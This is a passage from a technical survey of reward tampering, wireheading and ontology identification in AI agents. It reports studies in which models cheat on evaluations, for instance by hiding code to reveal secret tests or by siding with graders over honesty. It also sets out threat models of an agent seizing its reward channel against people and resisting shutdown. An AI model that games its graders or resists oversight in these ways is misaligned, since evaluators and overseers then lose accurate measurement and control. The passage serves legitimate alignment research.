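5. Some course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward. Cohen thinks this likely if the agent has a wide range of actions, but a sealed room that holds both the agent and its operator might rule it out.
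6. A very advanced agent can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible at all.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent tests the two models and adopts the proximal one. The last two assumptions then imply that the agent can take control of its reward and keep people from regaining control.

The premises about bias and cost depend on each other, because a bias that is overwhelming for a short-sighted agent may not be for a far-sighted one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the agent thinks the distal model is a million times as likely as the proximal one. A test uses up one unit of reward, and control of the camera would add 0.2 units per step. An agent that counts only its next five rewards expects to gain about a millionth of a unit from the test, so it doesn't run it. An agent that counts the next billion expects to gain about 200 units, so it does.

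The same long horizon explains why Cohen expects a catastrophe and not just a useless machine. After the agent has secured its camera, some risk always remains, such as a comet. The agent would take another precaution even if it only cut the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, because its utility function doesn't penalize using energy or materials. People need some of those resources to grow food. Cohen's interviewers suggested that the agent could more easily change the value in its own memory. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch it off, so it would still have to secure the computer against them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review similar arguments that AIXI would seek power to intervene in its reward.

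*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, among other works, examines rewards that are imperfect proxies for what people want. The number on the magic box's screen is perfect, so that explanation doesn't apply here. The agent goes wrong because the number has to reach it through a physical channel. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that more careful designers could have avoided the problem.

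### Turner's reply

These arguments concern what an agent would do if it maximised reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doubts that reinforcement learning usually produces such an agent. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward with the task incomplete over having the task completed with no reward.

In Turner's account, a training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, making it more likely to repeat the kind of processing that led to the reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was attending to rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and put it away. Later the robot learns that the button causes these adjustments. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press buttons and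 would put less rubbish away. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away therefore has a reason not to press it.

One reply is that training selects for high reward and so must select for agents whose goal is reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training also favours agents that head for red things. Evolution selected people for the number of their descendants, but most people don't make that their aim. Turner also discusses theorems guaranteeing that some learning algorithms end up with the reward-maximising policy. These theorems require the agent to try every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

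All of this is consistent with Ring and Orseau. Turner grants that AIXI is "explicitly a reward-maximizer" and would kill people and then feed itself reward forever. He claims that real training does not approach AIXI as systems become more capable. In a note added in 2023, he restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and don't use a model of the world to plan.

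This restriction leaves out an important class of agents, those that predict the reward from each possible plan and carry out the one with the highest prediction. Such an agent is a rough version of Hutter's equation, regardless of what its training strengthened. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, reports the writer Gwern's broader objection that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

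Cohen's reply applies even to agents without an explicit planner. An agent that must succeed at unfamiliar games has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should do. The agent can interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. Cohen also doubts that a system could obtain far more reward than any person without trying to. He thinks the comparison with evolution is weak, because evolution is slow and can test a trait only in real lives, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. But a training algorithm with a model of the world can test an agent in situations that have not happened yet.

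Turner is right that maximising reward doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. But the robot example depends on an agent that doesn't reason about reward when reinforcement learning begins. A language model has by then been trained on a great deal of text about reward and graders, so it can already reason about reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. It is now the most important one, and researchers can test it.

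### How trained models treat their graders

The evaluation group METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released in 2026. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It defines cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or to use methods that the task forbids.

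GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The result of the evaluation depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
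|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement and noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested other models by asking them to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer network, under rules about which systems they could attack. An automated monitor then read the models' reasoning and actions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time, and that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. When researchers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. AISI suggests that training methods, as well as ability, strongly affect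 how often models cheat.

Both studies record what models did but cannot show why. A model might exploit a test to get a high score, or because it has learned a loose idea of what counts as finishing the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate motives by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

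The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the two preferences are swapped. The documents name both parties because in early trials with only one, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that served its users looked just like one that served its grader.

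Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The models were checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
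| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations where the grader and another party preferred different styles, such as single or double quotation marks. The models sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

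These results count against a strong reading of Turner's essay, on which training by reward would leave a model largely indifferent to reward. But they don't show that the o3 checkpoints are reward optimisers in Turner's sense. In the promise test, the grader's preferred action also completes the task, so the model never has to choose between reward and the task. Højmark and colleagues' definition also includes models that please the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. The results apply only to the kinds of task tested, in models that had not yet received safety training.

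The evidence bears even less directly on ideal agents. Ring and Orseau's conclusion follows from their assumptions about a reward maximiser, and no observation of GPT-5.6 Sol could confirm or refute the algebra. Observations can help show whether real systems are becoming similar enough to that agent for the conclusion to matter. So far they support part of Cohen's first premise, since some trained models form beliefs about what produces their reward and act on them. They don't show a model working out a long-term plan to seize the channel that delivers reward. The tests of coding style come closer to Turner's criterion than the promise test does, because quotation marks don't affect whether the code works. But Højmark and colleagues measured only which style a model chose, not whether it would overwrite its own score if it could.

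## Utility computed from a learned model of the world

An agent that maximises a reward signal gains by taking control of the signal. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed an agent that infers a model of the world from its history and computes utility from that model instead of from a reward signal.

The idea came from introspection. Hibbard cares about the happiness of his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges how well things are going by his belief that they are resting in the kitchen, reasonably content. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs, because he knows that films are make-believe.

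### Finding a model and scoring its states

AIXI makes its predictions with every program that fits the history. Hibbard's agent picks a single program, which may include random choices:

$$\lambda(h) = \operatorname{argmax}_{q \in Q}\, P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in $h$ in response to the agent's actions, and $\rho(q)$ is the program's starting weight, again $2^{-|q|}$. By Bayes' theorem, their product is proportional to the program's probability given the history, so $\lambda(h)$ is the most probable program.

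Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives these observations a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. A program that imitates a fair coin gives them 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its starting weight is twice as large, so the agent picks it. But if the agent makes ten observations and eight are 1s, they are almost seven times as probable under the first program, so the agent picks that one despite its extra bit.

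The second step looks inside the chosen program. As it runs, the program passes through internal states that the agent never observes. Let $z$ be one possible sequence of these states. With $q = \lambda(h)$, the utility of the history is

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

This is the same weighted average as Hay's, with the states of a learned program in place of Hay's "effect".

Suppose the care agent has learned a program with one variable for the patient's health and another for the monitor reading. The agent alters the monitor and then sees "healthy". Its history includes both the alteration and the reading, so the program ignores the reading and the history scores only 0.3, the patient's chance of recovering without treatment. A utility function that depended only on observations could not make this correction, which is why Hibbard insists that utility must depend on actions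 too.

Designers can't name the program's variables in advance, because the agent has not yet learned the program. Hibbard instead has them supply a description, such as a person's name, address and photograph, which an algorithm then matches to something in the learned model. He proposes this for the physical world, which designers understand only in part. With a complete model, as in chess, they could write the utility function directly in terms of it, but if they knew nothing about the environment, they could not write one at all.

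Until step $M$, the agent follows a training utility function that rewards it for learning about its environment. It then switches to its "mature" utility function, which scores the model's states. Designers can fix $M$ or let the agent switch once its predictions are accurate enough, and the two functions can alternate afterwards so that learning continues. As one option for the training function, Hibbard's book suggests the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker, which gives the agent no reason to avoid harming anyone while it learns. The book later proposes a safer arrangement for powerful systems, in which a first-stage agent only builds a model and takes no actions. It learns by watching many simpler agents, each of which talks to one person and so never learns enough about society to manipulate it.

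Nobody knows an algorithm that always finds the most probable program, so the agent would have to search a limited set of programs or use approximate methods. Relying on one program also discards information. Suppose the most probable program has probability 0.6 and predicts that a new drug will certainly cure the patient, while another has probability 0.4 and predicts that the drug will certainly kill the patient. An agent that uses only the first program values the drug at 1 and prefers it to a standard treatment worth 0.8. An agent that averages over both programs values the drug at 0.6 and chooses the standard treatment.

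*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, averages over all programs, as AIXI does, but replaces the total reward with a utility $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ that depends on the program and the agent's actions. This handles uncertainty better, but it makes the utility function much harder to write, because $U$ would have to identify the patient in every program that could describe the world, however that program represents people. Hibbard's designers need to identify the patient in only one.

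### The value of an honest observation

Hibbard supports his proposal with two small examples. In the second, the world contains a true-or-false variable $s$, whose value is drawn at random every four steps and stays fixed between draws. The agent normally observes $s$, but it can throw a switch and observe a value of its own choosing instead, which makes the switch a simple delusion box. The agent gets utility 1 whenever its previous action correctly predicted the current value of $s$, and 0 otherwise.

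During training the agent learns that $s$ and its observation are distinct. If the agent throws the switch for a step or two and then releases it, the observation returns to its earlier value. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for $s$.

If the agent leaves the switch alone, it predicts $s$ correctly on three of every four steps and guesses on the fourth, when the world makes a new draw. Its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it keeps the switch on, it never learns the result of any draw, so every prediction is a guess and its average utility is 0.5. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone.

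If the agent in the example got utility for predicting its observation instead of $s$, it could make the observation match its prediction every time.

| What the agent must predict | Switch off | Switch always on |
|---|---|---|
| Its own observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable $s$ | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent sees the current value of $s$ before making its next prediction. In Hibbard's general framework, the agent acts before it observes at each step, so it would also have to guess on the step after each draw. Its average would then be 0.75, still better than 0.5.

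In the first example, three variables follow a repeating pattern, with a 1 per cent chance of a break at each step. The agent sees two of them and has to match the third, which it never observes. It can infer that a third exists because the pattern it sees is seven steps long, and two true-or-false variables have only four combinations. Hibbard calculates that the agent is right on 99 per cent of steps if it never uses the delusion box and on 50 per cent if it always does. Even one step in the box lowers its accuracy slightly, because the pattern might break during that step.

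Hibbard generalizes from these cases that an agent unsure of the state of the world can't choose the best action for it. Uncertainty therefore lowers the agent's utility, and the agent needs accurate observations to reduce that uncertainty. He acknowledges that two examples don't prove this for a broad class of agents. He also points out that the explanation fails in a deterministic world, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking and gains nothing more from accurate observations. He responds that our universe is not deterministic.

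Randomness alone doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid the switch at every step, though, because an observation has value only if it could change what the agent does next. In the second example, the agent needs only one accurate observation after each draw, so it could use the switch on the other three steps without losing anything. Hibbard compares only an agent that never uses the switch with one that always does.

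Giving the care agent a second decision shows the difference. As before, the first treatment works with probability 0.8. A second treatment would cure a patient who is still ill with probability 0.8, but would make a recovered patient ill again with probability 0.3. With an accurate monitor, the agent gives the second treatment only to patients who need it, and the chance of a healthy patient at the end is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.96. If the agent has altered the monitor, it can't tell who is still ill, so it must treat everyone again, which gives 0.72, or no one, which gives 0.8. The accurate monitor therefore raises the best achievable chance by 0.16. But if the second treatment were harmless to healthy patients, the agent could give it to everyone and reach 0.96 without checking the monitor. It would then have no reason to keep the monitor accurate.

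The agent would have no reason to alter the monitor either, since a false reading doesn't raise its estimate of the patient's health. This protection is more dependable than one based on the value of information, because it holds even if the agent doesn't need its observations.

### Which part of the model counts

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, turned this second protection into a short theorem. They divide the state of the world into an inner state $\check{s}$, such as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard, and a part $d$ that records how the agent has distorted its signals. If utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action is

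$$V(a) = \sum_{\check{s},\,d} P(\check{s}, d \mid a)\,u(\check{s}) = \sum_{\check{s}} P(\check{s} \mid a)\,u(\check{s})$$

The distortion drops out of the sum, so the agent gains nothing from it. The theorem doesn't require a random world or an agent that wants information, but it covers only a single action. Hibbard told the researchers who proved it that his utility functions were different in spirit from theirs, though they think a similar argument applies to both.

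The condition on $u$ is essential, as a counterexample from Everitt and Hutter shows. If utility is the reward that arrives after distortion, it is still a function of the state of the world, because that state includes the distortion, but an agent that maximises it will delude itself. The care agent's model likewise has variables for both the patient's health and the monitor reading, and a utility function attached to the reading would bring back all the problems of a reward signal. Computing utility from a learned model therefore removes the incentive to tamper only if the utility depends on the right part of the model, which here is the patient's health.

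The agent may not learn a model that separates the patient's health from the monitor's reading. If nobody altered the monitor during training, a program with one variable for both fits the history as well as a program with two. The one-variable program is also likely to be shorter, in which case the agent picks it. The description "the patient's health" would then match the variable that also determines the reading. Cohen's agent faced a similar ambiguity between the number on a screen and the number a camera recorded, and resolved it by experiment. Hibbard's agent can do the same, but here the outcome is good because the experiment gives the agent a separate variable for what its designers care about. The training phase therefore has to include some tampering with the monitor, under conditions where this does no damage.

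A model can also be wrong in more ordinary ways, and its errors carry over into the utility computed from it. In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) imagines mistaking a pistol on a table for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. He concludes that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than by deluding themselves. This conclusion fits the pistol example, where the model makes a bad prediction and the agent may be the first to suffer. It is less reassuring about an agent that predicts well but whose variable for "health" actually tracks sedation. That agent would succeed in sedating patients, and its accurate predictions would give it no sign that anything was wrong.

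### Today's model or a later one

To plan, the agent has to score histories that have not happened yet. By the end of such a history, it would have learned more and might have a different model, so designers must decide whether to score that history with the present model or the later one.

Suppose the care agent could fake medical evidence so well that its later model would put the chance of recovery at 0.95. If the agent scores plans with that later model, faking the evidence gets 0.95 and beats treatment, which gets 0.8. If it uses its current model, which accounts for the faking, faking gets 0.3. An ideal reasoner would remember faking the evidence and not be fooled, but an agent with limited memory or approximate learning might be.

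The essay *Universal agents and utility functions* describes three agents whose utility functions change over time. The first judges the future by the function it has now, and the second by whichever function it has at each moment. The third judges the future by the function it will end up with, and it deludes itself whenever it can.

In his book, Hibbard chooses the present model. He writes the utility function with two arguments, $u(h_m, h)$, where $h_m$ is the history from which the agent learned its model and $h$ is the possible future history that the model scores. He compares the agent to a man holding a syringe of an addictive drug. The man might be satisfied as an addict, but he refuses the drug because he judges that future by what he cares about now, including his health, family and work.

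Computing utility from a learned model creates a problem because the current model is only an approximation. The agent's designers want it to improve the model as it learns, and each improvement changes the utility function. These updates are part of the agent's definition, not actions it chooses. But the agent chooses its other actions to maximise its current utility function, and it may calculate that disabling the updates would score higher. For example, if the current model equates sedation with health, and the agent can foresee that a better model would end the sedation, then the update would lower utility as the agent currently measures it.

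Hibbard calls this an "inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition". He also applies the phrase to a wider class of problems, such as an agent that maximises utility under constraints and therefore tries to remove them. In 2012 he had proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not choose to rewrite its own utility function. That result rules out one way an agent could delude itself, but it doesn't solve the problem of updates, because an agent that prefers its present function also has a reason to resist improvements to it.

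Hibbard offers two answers. The first is to give the first-stage agent more data and computing power, so that the acting agent starts with a more accurate utility function. This makes later corrections smaller but doesn't change how the agent treats them. The second, more ambitious answer is an agent that models itself. It records how its changing utility function has scored past actions and learns to predict the score of its next action. Hibbard argues that such an agent learns the procedure for updating its values along with the values themselves, so it has no reason to remove the updates. It does, however, have a reason to make people easier to please, since their changed values would affect later scores. He therefore adds a test that gives a score of 0 to past actions that raised utility by changing people's values.

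### Corrupted inputs and corrupted reward functions

Protecting the care agent against false monitor readings does not protect it against changes to the program that computes its utility. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate problems. Its "reward function" is the program that turns information about the world into a number, as the utility function does here. Input tampering means falsifying the information that reaches this program, as when the care agent alters its monitor. Reward function tampering means changing the program itself or the feedback that trains it, for example by editing the code so that illness scores 1.

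The method is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. The agent may lack such a reason even when a path exists, so the diagrams can rule out a reason but can't confirm one.

In one example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on certain tiles to change what rocks and diamonds are worth. An ordinary reward maximiser uses these tiles to make both valuable and collects both.

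The remedy here is to score every possible future with the reward function that the agent has now. Changing the tiles then gains it nothing, because the changed function will not do the scoring. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and distinguish two versions of it:

- An agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later actions tries to keep the old one. On the grid it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.
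- An agent that plans as if all its later actions will follow today's function has no reason to protect that function or to change it. It doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations. Scoring future outcomes with the current reward function doesn't help, because that function also counts the fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. One is a reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input, and so could reward only the correct sequence of moves, which on this grid is one step up, one step right, and then stop. Designers who could write such a function would hardly need it, and the same is true of Dewey's construction, which gives utility 1 for following a chosen policy. The other remedy is Hibbard's, which they call belief-based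 reward.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Score the future with today's reward function | Corrupted reward function | Some versions protect a mistaken function |
| Learn the intended reward function in a way the agent's actions can't bias | Corrupted reward function | Designers must say how feedback relates to what people want, or predict what feedback they would have given |
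| Score the whole history | Corrupted input | A useful function is hard to write |
| Score the agent's beliefs | Corrupted input | The function must interpret the beliefs correctly |

Designers can combine these remedies, for instance by having an agent score its beliefs about the future with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, such an agent would have no instrumental reason for either kind of tampering. One assumption is that nothing outside the agent responds directly to its reward function or its model. If people could read its reward function, the agent might change it to persuade them to cooperate.

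They criticise Hibbard for showing only that his method works in specific cases, and their analysis explains more precisely when it works. Scoring an agent's beliefs makes its model a new source of error. Suppose a model represents 90 per cent confidence that a patient is healthy as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number as the probability of health would now treat a healthy patient as ill, though the patient has not changed. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the training, or to make sure the reward function changes along with the model. An agent that plans as if its present model will stay in use has no reason to interfere. This partly resolves the inconsistency that Hibbard described, but the agent's plans then rest on a false assumption about itself.

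Even without tampering, belief-based reward works only if the reward function can correctly determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. If it evaluates some beliefs incorrectly, the agent can score well by forming those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues add that the beliefs may not contain the relevant facts. A model that learns only to predict observations need not represent a patient's pain unless some possible observation would reveal it.

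## Connecting a specification to things in the model

An agent that scores its beliefs with the utility function "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" needs some way to pick out its belief about John Smith. Hibbard relies on an algorithm that matches the designers' description to the agent's learned model. He leaves the matching to research on recognising people and objects. His proof that the utility function is computable requires only that the algorithm always stops, even if it finds no match.

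Hibbard's first toy world shows how a match can fail. The description "the environment variable that is not observed" works there because the agent observes two of the three variables. The description would fit nothing if the world had only those two, and if there were a fourth, also unobserved, it would fit two variables and make the utility function ambiguous. Hibbard says that an agent without a match may fail, or may keep learning to try to find one.

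A specification is also an assumption about what the world contains. Hibbard thinks designers will usually know enough about the physical world to make good assumptions. He adds that using a reward signal doesn't remove the need for them, because designers who rely on one already assume that the environment will reward the right things.

### The diamond maximiser

A match can also fail when learning changes the agent's ontology. In this literature, an ontology is the set of things a model contains, such as atoms or patients. The ontology identification problem is how to keep a utility function referring to the same things in the world after such a change.

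*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses a version of this problem that leaves out the vagueness of human values. The task is to write a formula for an agent that would make as much diamond as it could if it ran on an impossibly large computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, which looks as exact as a goal can be.

*Ontology identification*, an article on the website Arbital, explains why designers can't simply replace AIXI's reward with this number. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict what its webcam will show. Designers know how to read a program's predictions, but not the rest of the program. Even if the program contains a model of every atom in the room, there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that model.

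The variant of AIXI that scores each program directly could fail too. If the world is more complicated than any program the agent considers, all of its hypotheses are approximations, and it keeps those that predict its inputs. A program that leaves out a silent patient's pain may predict the images from a hospital camera as well as one that includes it, and the agent gives it more weight if it is shorter. A utility function that depends on pain then has nothing to evaluate in the hypothesis with the most weight.

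The article next considers hypotheses that people can read. Its agent considers only universes made of classical atoms, described in a known format in which carbon is type 6 and each atom has a list of its bonds. The utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. But the real universe follows quantum physics, so the simplest classical universe that fits the agent's experiments contains a gigantic computer, itself made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe around that computer, and it isn't clear what the agent would do in ours as a result.

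In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considers an agent that is meant to make diamond and can adopt better physics. Its programmers build a tool that finds the atoms in the agent's first model. Later the agent learns a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool finds no atoms in it, so every plan scores 0 under the new physics. If the agent still gives a probability of one in a million to carbon atoms being fundamental, a plan that would make one diamond in that case has an expected utility of 0.000001. The agent prefers this plan to any plan that would make no diamond in that case, whatever the two plans do to the world we live in.

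Both agents ignore the real universe because it adds nothing to their expected utility. The agent with classical hypotheses gives it zero probability, and the agent Soares describes gives it zero value.

*Ontology identification* predicts that this problem will start when an agent merely finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows, which could happen long before it discovers any new physics. For example, a care agent might begin with one variable for a patient's health and later replace it with a thousand variables for organs and blood chemistry.

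### De Blanc's translation

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named the problem and tried to solve a small case of it. De Blanc noted that AIXI avoids the problem because the set of possible observations stays the same however the agent's model changes. He rejected that approach because designers care about the world, and a reward is only a proxy for it.

His method translates each state of the new model into states of the old one, where the utilities are known. The translation $\phi$ (phi) gives probabilities, so the utility of a new state $s$ is an average over old states $s'$:

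$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

To find a good translation, de Blanc also looks for a map $\psi$ (psi) in the other direction, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Start with a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The search minimises the total mismatch:

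$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

Here $T^x$ is the table of what action $x$ does in each state, $A$ is the table of what the agent sees in each state, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (The two terms with $A$ follow de Blanc's description in words. The formula he prints has an extra map in each, which makes the matrices the wrong size.)

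He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The last column of the table shows his translation applied to a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility, if the goal was the right end | Utility, if the goal was the second cell |
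|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the result is what most people would expect. For the other goal, the middle cell gets half credit. Half credit makes no sense if the designers chose the second cell because it held a charging point, and the agent could not have worked this out from the two models.

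The translation is also rough. When the agent moves right from the middle of the new corridor, it certainly arrives in cell 4, but predicting the move through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. This was the best translation from ten runs of a simple search, which kept producing different answers.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped that others would improve on it. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes unmanageable when there are many. It doesn't handle new sensors, continuous quantities or time steps of a different size. He also suggested finding out how people reinterpret their values when their understanding of the world changes.

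The corridor may be an easy case, because the new model only divides the same space more finely. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the term "ontology identification" covers many problems of different difficulty, and treats changes of granularity as one broad category of them.

### Finding the valued things again

Designers could instead keep the procedure that found diamonds in the first model and rerun it on each new model. *Ontology identification* suggests a program that searches for things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Soares suggests that the agent keep its labelled examples and reinterpret them whenever it finds a better explanation of its data. He thinks this is promising but says formalising it would require new ideas.

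Looking for causes requires a model that represents them. The dynamic Bayesian networks in Hibbard's examples do, because they record which variables influence which others, but an arbitrary program might not. A network can also obscure what it represents if its most natural way to represent the world is to simulate another program that does the actual modeling.

Both works also call for models with several levels. People think about wings when they design an aeroplane and about atoms when they do chemistry, and they know that the wing is made of atoms. If an agent's model had a level for diamonds or patients as well as one for particles, new particle physics might leave the upper level unchanged. In 2015, *Ontology identification* reported no known formal proposal for probability theory on such models, even with unlimited computing power.

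Better physics can raise questions that the original specification left open. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, counts as carbon. The article compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees, whose brains have many of the same parts as human brains, in different proportions. A rule that redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities also determines how chimpanzees are treated, whether or not its author thought of them. De Blanc's method would probably count carbon-14 as carbon because the two behave almost identically, but it would do so without considering what anyone wanted.

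The agent could ask its programmers, which is sensible as long as it can still identify them. If its specification describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model of physics has no carbon atoms, it can't identify programmers in that model any more than it can identify diamonds.

### Utility over computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to avoid translating between physical models altogether. They begin by objecting that AIXI's hypotheses have to output the agent's own observations, so the laws of physics alone are not a hypothesis. A hypothesis also needs "bridge rules" that map particles to camera pixels.

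In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy describes someone throwing a towel over the agent's camera. For AIXI, "all the pixels go black" is a very simple event, so a hypothesis that the constants of nature change whenever this happens is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, and AIXI has to take it seriously. A physicist would dismiss the hypothesis, because a covered camera is a complicated arrangement of matter with no special place in the universe. A rule that translates physics into paperclips or patients creates the same problem, since it makes "physics changes when all the paperclips are red" simple to state.

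Kosoy and Appel define utility over computations instead. The agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, and the agent locates itself by searching for where its own source code is running. For a diamond maximiser, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines diamond. Kosoy and Appel hope the utility function can still refer to those computations after the agent stops believing in fundamental atoms.

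This needs a definition of when the universe runs a computation. Take two computations that can each give 0 or 1. Their results could be (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1). Suppose everything that happens in the universe is compatible with (1,0) and (1,1) but not with the other two. Then the first computation has run and given 1, and the second has not run, because nothing depends on its result.

A function called the bridge transform extends this to probabilities. Suppose a light would be on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so the probability that the program did not run is at most 0.3. The agent works with a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them, much like Wyeth and Hutter's pessimistic agent.

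The transform restricts what the agent can want in a strange way. It can establish that a computation ran but never that it didn't, because a closer look at the universe might always reveal more computations. The utility function must therefore obey a "monotonicity principle", which says that running more computations can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself are always welcome, which Kosoy and Appel note is a reason for it to resist shutdown. Under the same principle, a care agent could never prefer that a patient's agony not happen at all.

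People seem able to regard some worlds as worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel thought the most likely explanation was that people are not perfect physicalists. They also considered other responses, including that the formalism might be wrong, that no agent can be certain death is the end, and that we should simply accept the principle. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction by changing the formalism. It uses a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities in which as few computations as possible run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar step in 2021 but expected it to interfere with learning, because it conflicts with their results about refining a model.

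Designers still have to say which computation they value, and although they can write down atomic physics, nobody can write down the computation that is John Smith's health. The approach also treats a computation as the same wherever it runs. That may be right for minds, but it also seems to imply that a detailed enough computer simulation of diamonds counts as diamonds, which is odd.

### Concepts in people's own models

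John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that, unlike in the cases so far, the words in a specification may not have a clear meaning even at the start, because people's values also refer to things in their own models. People can only infer a friend's happiness, but they care about the happiness itself, not their estimate of it. Similarly, a person who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and is not content with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

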